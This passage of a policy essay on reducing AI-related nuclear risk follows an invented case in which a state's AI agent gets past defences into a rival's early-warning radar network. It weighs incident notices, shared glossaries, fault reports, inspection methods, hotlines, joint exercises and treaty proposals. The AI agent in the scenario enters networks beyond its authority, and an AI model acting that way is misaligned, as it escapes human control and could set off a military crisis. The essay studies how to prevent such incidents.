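The addresses, account name and times would let Borovian engineers look for the agent in their own records. The digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file, would let them recognise the file without Averia sending them a copy. Governments could adapt an existing format for such notices. According to NIST, the American standards agency, the draft international standard ISO/IEC 25870 specifies the minimum data needed to describe an AI incident.

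Averia should leave out the agent's design, its full instructions and the method it used to get past each defence. The method could help Borovia fix the weakness, but it could also help a third party that intercepted the message, and Averia can discuss it later. The notice should not guess who was to blame or repeat anything the agent copied about the radar.

Most importantly, Averia should give Borovia the evidence and let it choose its own remedy, rather than tell it to shut down the server. A shutdown might be the safest way to remove the file, but it would also switch off part of the radar, which an attacker would want.

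Mentioning the warning system has the drawback of showing that Averia can recognise the network. But without that line, a duty officer might forward the notice only to the weather office, and it could fail to reach the warning system's operators, as Norway's rocket notice did in 1995.

### Why would Borovia doubt the notice?

An attacker preparing a strike could send the same message to make Borovia relax. The matching records would prove that the agent existed and came from Averia, but not that the intrusion was an accident. Averia might even have disclosed one agent to hide another.

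Borovia could still learn something from its search. Suppose its commanders first put the chance that the intrusion is preparation for an attack at 20%. If they find only what the notice described, a result that might follow 90% of accidents and 15% of attacks, the chance falls to 4%. If they also find a second intruder that the notice did not mention, a result that might follow 5% of accidents and 60% of attacks, the chance rises to 75%. These figures are invented, but they show why Averia should admit that there may be other copies. If it claims too much certainty, it could make the crisis worse even if it is being honest.

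Real rivals would also interpret a message in light of their history. In March 2026 a spokeswoman for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) accused the United States of placing tools in Chinese infrastructure in advance, even before AI. She was responding to reports that the Pentagon was discussing automated reconnaissance of China's power grids and sensitive networks with AI companies. The United States has also acknowledged using cyber capabilities in its 2025 strikes on Iranian nuclear sites and against Venezuela in January 2026, according to *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*. American officials are equally suspicious of Chinese hackers, so either side would find it hard to believe that an incident was an accident.

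The recipient may also not reply in time. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in The Straits Times, says China's leadership may need days to settle on a response. This is a serious objection to any channel that depends on conversation, but a notice with checkable details is useful even if nobody answers, provided someone reads it and sends it to the right engineers.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings and a joint review after each incident. Their model is a maritime safety agreement under which American and Chinese military officers discuss encounters at sea. At such a review, Averia could show the agent's log to Borovian engineers, who could compare it with their own. The review would come too late for the first crisis, but it would help Borovia decide how much to trust the next notice.

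### Two glossaries side by side

Members of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue found early on that they lacked shared definitions, so the American and Chinese teams each wrote a glossary of their own side's definitions. The American team published its first terms in August 2024 and added ten more by January 2026, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024).

This method suits rivals better than the consensus the P5 used for their glossary of nuclear terms. If two definitions differ, both sides can see the difference, and neither has to give way. For example, Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) defines weapons as devices used to kill enemy forces, destroy facilities or defend against attack. It defines "weapons and equipment" more broadly, to include related technical equipment. A Chinese promise about AI "weapons" might therefore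 leave out warning software that a promise about "weapons and equipment" would cover.

Official statements on human control still need this kind of comparison. Russia's report to the 2026 NPT Review Conference stated that human involvement and judgement play a "decisive role" in the field of nuclear weapons, according to an unofficial translation in the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. This written position can be compared with those of other states, though "decisive" is no clearer than "control". Jiang acknowledges the wider problem in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, which calls for more research into real military uses to determine what meaningful human control looks like in practice.

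Risk categories would help an incident desk decide what to treat as urgent. Sisson has proposed a hierarchy of risks, which Xiao Qian of Tsinghua considers a constructive way to begin a dialogue (Xiao, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*). In a simple version, any unexplained AI activity in a warning or launch network would get the highest priority, regardless of the harm it had done. An intrusion into a hospital would also be urgent, though for other reasons, while a faulty chatbot in an army office could wait for the next meeting.

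The incident channel can start before experts agree on a full glossary, which they could argue over for years while armed forces install the software. Its staff need only a few working definitions, such as what counts as an "agent", and can revise them after each incident.

### Failure reports as routine mail

Sharing testing methods would do more to prevent a false alarm than sharing definitions. Suppose an engineer reports that a warning program mistook a research rocket for a submarine-launched missile after an update changed how it filled in missing radar readings. The engineer adds that colleagues found the fault by replaying old launches and have fixed it. A rival's engineers could delete some readings from their own recordings and check whether their program makes the same mistake. They would learn that the first country's software fills gaps in radar data, but not where its radars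 are or what they cannot detect.

Reports of repaired faults could also give the incident channel's staff the regular practice that New START's notices once provided. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), the AI industry's safety body, distinguishes information sharing, which is continuous and often informal, from incident reporting, which begins when a specific event meets set criteria. Elmgren and Koh borrow this distinction and want regular non-emergency exchanges to keep the channel in use. Fault reports would serve as such exchanges, and after fifty useful ones the recipient would have more reason to take an urgent notice seriously.

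Failure reports would also catch problems that an emergency channel would miss, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance, which Elmgren and Koh's definition of an incident excludes. A warning program that raises slightly more false alarms each month could be more dangerous than one that fails obviously, because its crew may not notice the change.

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose limiting the official dialogue to a modest exchange of technical best practices. They want it to cover reliability failures, cybersecurity and weapons-related misuse, but not export controls or access to American models. They also want senior officials to bring technical experts.

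RAND's worry that American help could make Chinese AI more capable applies most to tests that would also improve targeting. A practical rule would be to share tests for false alarms but not tests of how well a system finds submarines or missile launchers.

A state can also test its own command system before talking to other states. The United States conducted a nuclear fail-safe review in 2022, and Su and colleagues at SIPRI recommend that any future review include AI failures and threats to information security. Reviewers could ask whether corrupted data can reach a leader and whether an operator can stop an automated process. If a government published the questions but kept the answers secret, it would give its rivals a useful checklist at little risk to itself.

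### Keeping agents out of nuclear command

Sisson and Jiang's pledge would still allow a person to order a cyberattack on nuclear command. That makes it easier for armed forces to accept than a full ban, but less reassuring. Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) lists the broader option of agreeing not to attack nuclear command systems at all. Pugwash, an organisation of scientists concerned with weapons and war, convened 20 specialists for the workshop on 13 July. Its account records a range of views, not a consensus.

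The broader promise has a partial precedent in a 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities, which commits the American and Soviet armed forces to prevent interference with command networks when it could harm the other side's personnel or equipment. SIPRI recommends it as inspiration for rules on how military AI behaves. But its negotiators wrote it for forces operating near each other in peacetime, and it does not deal with AI agents or with spying that leaves equipment undamaged.

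A pledge would do little to help Borovian officers who had just found an intruder decide whether the agent had malfunctioned or a person had sent it. It would be more useful earlier, if it led Averia to build technical limits into its agents. An agent that could not enter a foreign military network without a person's approval would have stopped at the weather office, or at least at the radar's maintenance server.

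The limits of nuclear command are hard to define. The US Air Force alone has over 100 nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) systems, and Shanahan describes a "staggering number" of other networks and sensors that feed into them or could. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* warns that Pentagon plans to integrate nuclear and conventional command would add to the confusion.

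States could list the protected networks, but attackers could use the list to choose targets. A safer rule would require a person's approval before an AI agent enters any foreign military network, whatever its purpose. States would not have to reveal which networks were nuclear. Armed forces would object that waiting for approval slows them down in a cyber conflict. That objection has some merit when an agent has seconds to block an intruder in its own country's network, but much less when the agent is about to enter a rival's radar station.

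### What could inspectors check?

A government that received such a pledge would want to know whether its rival was keeping it. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) lists the difficulty of verifying international agreements among its five principles for using AI in this field. Inspecting the code would be intrusive, and it would also be inconclusive because the owner could replace the program after the inspectors left.

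A state could give inspectors the digital fingerprint of its warning program without showing them the code, and later let them watch the machine calculate the fingerprint again. A match would suggest that nobody had changed the file. But it would not show what the program did, and a dishonest state could rig the machine to display the expected fingerprint.

| What inspectors check | What it could show | What it could not show |
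|---|---|---|
| Digital fingerprint of a program | The file has probably not changed since the last visit | What the program does, or whether another copy runs elsewhere |
| Physical separation | No visible cable joins the warning computer to the launch equipment | Hidden or wireless links, or connections at another site |
| A rehearsed alarm | Officers know a procedure for checking a warning and have time to follow it | Whether they follow it when no visitors are present |
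| Selected records of past alarms | Someone recorded a check at the time | Whether the host left out or altered records |

Physical separation between AI and launch systems is the most promising thing to inspect if rivals fear automatic launch, because an inspector can follow a cable without understanding a neural network. But inspectors would have to enter some of the most secret rooms in the country, so a government might show them a training site or a retired command post first. Such a visit would prove less, but inspectors could still learn how the system is supposed to work.

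Letting foreign visitors inspect procedures would reveal even less about the software. They could watch a duty crew receive a simulated alarm, consult a second sensor and call a superior. They could time each step and ask an officer what happens if the sensors disagree. The crew would probably follow the procedures more carefully than usual, but officers who have practised a check in front of visitors are more likely to remember it in a real alarm.

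None of these methods could prove that a state uses no AI in nuclear command. Saltini's proposed moratorium on language models would face this problem, since a model could run on any ordinary computer in the system. A promise that an officer will perform a particular check is easier to verify because inspectors could watch the officer do it.

Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, warns against worst-case thinking in verification and proposes an exchange between experts on the subject. Inspectors verifying that officers perform a check, for example, could reasonably look for signs that officers routinely skip it and accept that they would miss an occasional lapse. Panda also wants technical work to begin before a political opening appears. Rivals could start by practicing on an invented warning program, with one team trying to hide a forbidden connection and the other trying to find it.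 They would learn which methods work without opening a real command post to inspection.

In the Pugwash account, some workshop participants argue that the difficulty of verification should not prevent early agreement on basic norms, such as never letting AI make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The account also mentions restrictions on unannounced software updates. A state might, for example, announce that it had changed a warning program but not say how. Rivals would then know to expect odd behaviour, but an attacker could also learn from frequent announcements when a new and poorly tested version was in use.

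### Shared screens and stronger lines

A joint warning centre would give officers more information to check than a written notice would. Washington and Moscow agreed to open one in 2000 but failed to do so. Missile defence would again be an obstacle, since Donald Trump announced a large expansion of American air and missile defences, the Golden Dome, in January 2025.

A smaller centre could compare recordings instead of live data. In July 2026 China tested a missile over the Pacific, its third such test there, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). After such a test, American, Chinese and Russian officers could meet to compare the launch time, number of missiles and direction of flight that their software had reported. A difference between their reports might expose a fault in one program.

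It might also expose a blind spot in the sensors, as Podvig feared a live exchange would. States could reduce this risk by comparing only the false alarms they chose to disclose, but the meetings would then be less informative, and a country with an embarrassing record might disclose nothing. The meetings would not help in the first minutes of a crisis, but they could make the software more reliable beforehand.

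CATALINK would connect leaders rather than the crews who run early-warning systems. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, is developing it as a resilient communications system for many countries. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in the institute's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency.

The case for a single shared network is strongest outside the American-Russian relationship, which has had a hotline since 1963. Linking every pair of the nine nuclear-armed states would take 36 separate lines. A shared network would need only nine terminals, and a leader could send the same explanation to several governments at once. India, for example, could inform both Pakistan and China if it accidentally launched a missile. Cryptographically signed written messages would also be harder to fake than a familiar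 voice on the telephone.

A stronger network would help if an attack had destroyed the ordinary lines or if two states had never built a line between them, but it could not have made China take the American call during the balloon incident of 2023. Some governments might distrust equipment that an American organisation designed, so they would need to inspect it or build their own terminals to a common standard.

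### Practising with the other side

Countries usually run exercises on their own, which limits what they can learn about a rival. On 21 July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, ran a simulated crisis over Taiwan for members of two congressional committees. The lawmakers played the US government and, according to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese government.

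Such an agent can produce quick and varied attacks, but it cannot show how Chinese officers would interpret an American explanation, because Americans chose what it learned from. In a joint exercise, one team could send Averia's notice and the other could write down what it thought the notice meant. The organisers could compare that with what the sender intended, and measure how long the notice took to reach the radar crew.

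Officials may object that an exercise would teach a rival how they make decisions, or that players would act more reasonably than they would in a real crisis. Both problems are likely. An exercise that tests only the communication channel, with invented countries and weapons, would give away much less than a full war game. It would also expose faults such as a mistranslated term or a duty officer who does not know whom to call, whether or not players behave as they would in a real crisis.

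Retired officers and experts could take part first, as they have in earlier unofficial simulations. Serving duty officers would eventually need to join, because they would handle the real message.

### The treaty that Nobel laureates want

The most ambitious proposal comes from the Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace, which the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War adopted on 16 July 2026. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin, 2026) describes the meeting at the Vatican, which drew more than 200 people, including laureates, scientists and religious leaders. The meeting centred on an encyclical by Pope Leo XIV, but the declaration came from the assembly and binds no government.

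The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. Every government would say its own use was careful, so negotiators would have to replace "reckless" with something more specific. They might ban any connection that lets software send a launch order, or require a second source for every warning. An officer could explain either rule to a rival, and inspectors could check parts of it.

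A treaty could survive a change of president better than informal promises could, and it could cover states that the American-Chinese dialogue leaves out. But none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for the UN's non-binding resolution on the same subject. Yang's *‘Machine warfare is coming’* reports that Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, considers a global convention on military AI unlikely in the short term. The Pugwash account also expresses doubt that a single treaty would be enough, because AI has so many uses and private companies develop much of it.

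The European Leadership Network replies that governments can take smaller steps while they discuss a treaty. It suggests exchanging national principles on human control, giving notice of exercises that involve autonomous systems, and agreeing procedures for AI incidents. It also supports the declaration's call for repeated fail-safe reviews. These steps would be useful even without a treaty, though governments that oppose one could use them as an excuse to delay it.

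SIPRI's October 2025 recommendations include a narrower ban on nuclear weapons that operate autonomously, and perhaps on conventional systems that could carry a nuclear warhead, so that states could not avoid the ban by labeling a nuclear system conventional. SIPRI considers this a concrete goal that is achievable in the near term because no such weapon is thought to be in operation. That seems optimistic, since Russia would probably have to abandon or redesign Poseidon, its nuclear-armed underwater drone. The ban also would not cover a warning program that misled a president.

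SIPRI is more convincing when it suggests rules for how AI-enabled forces behave near one another. It doubts that states will accept blanket bans on technology that might give them an advantage. States could build on a voluntary 2014 code for naval encounters in the western Pacific, which China, France, Russia and the United States have joined. A new rule might require an underwater drone to surface and identify itself if it lost contact with its operators near another country's coast. That country's navy could see whether the drone followed the rule without inspecting any software.

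SIPRI also considers a new forum for AI and nuclear weapons unrealistic. It proposes starting with talks between pairs or small groups of states and eventually seeking a declaration from the UN Security Council. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing promised eleven months later fits that approach, but the two governments have not yet decided whether the channel covers a warning radar.
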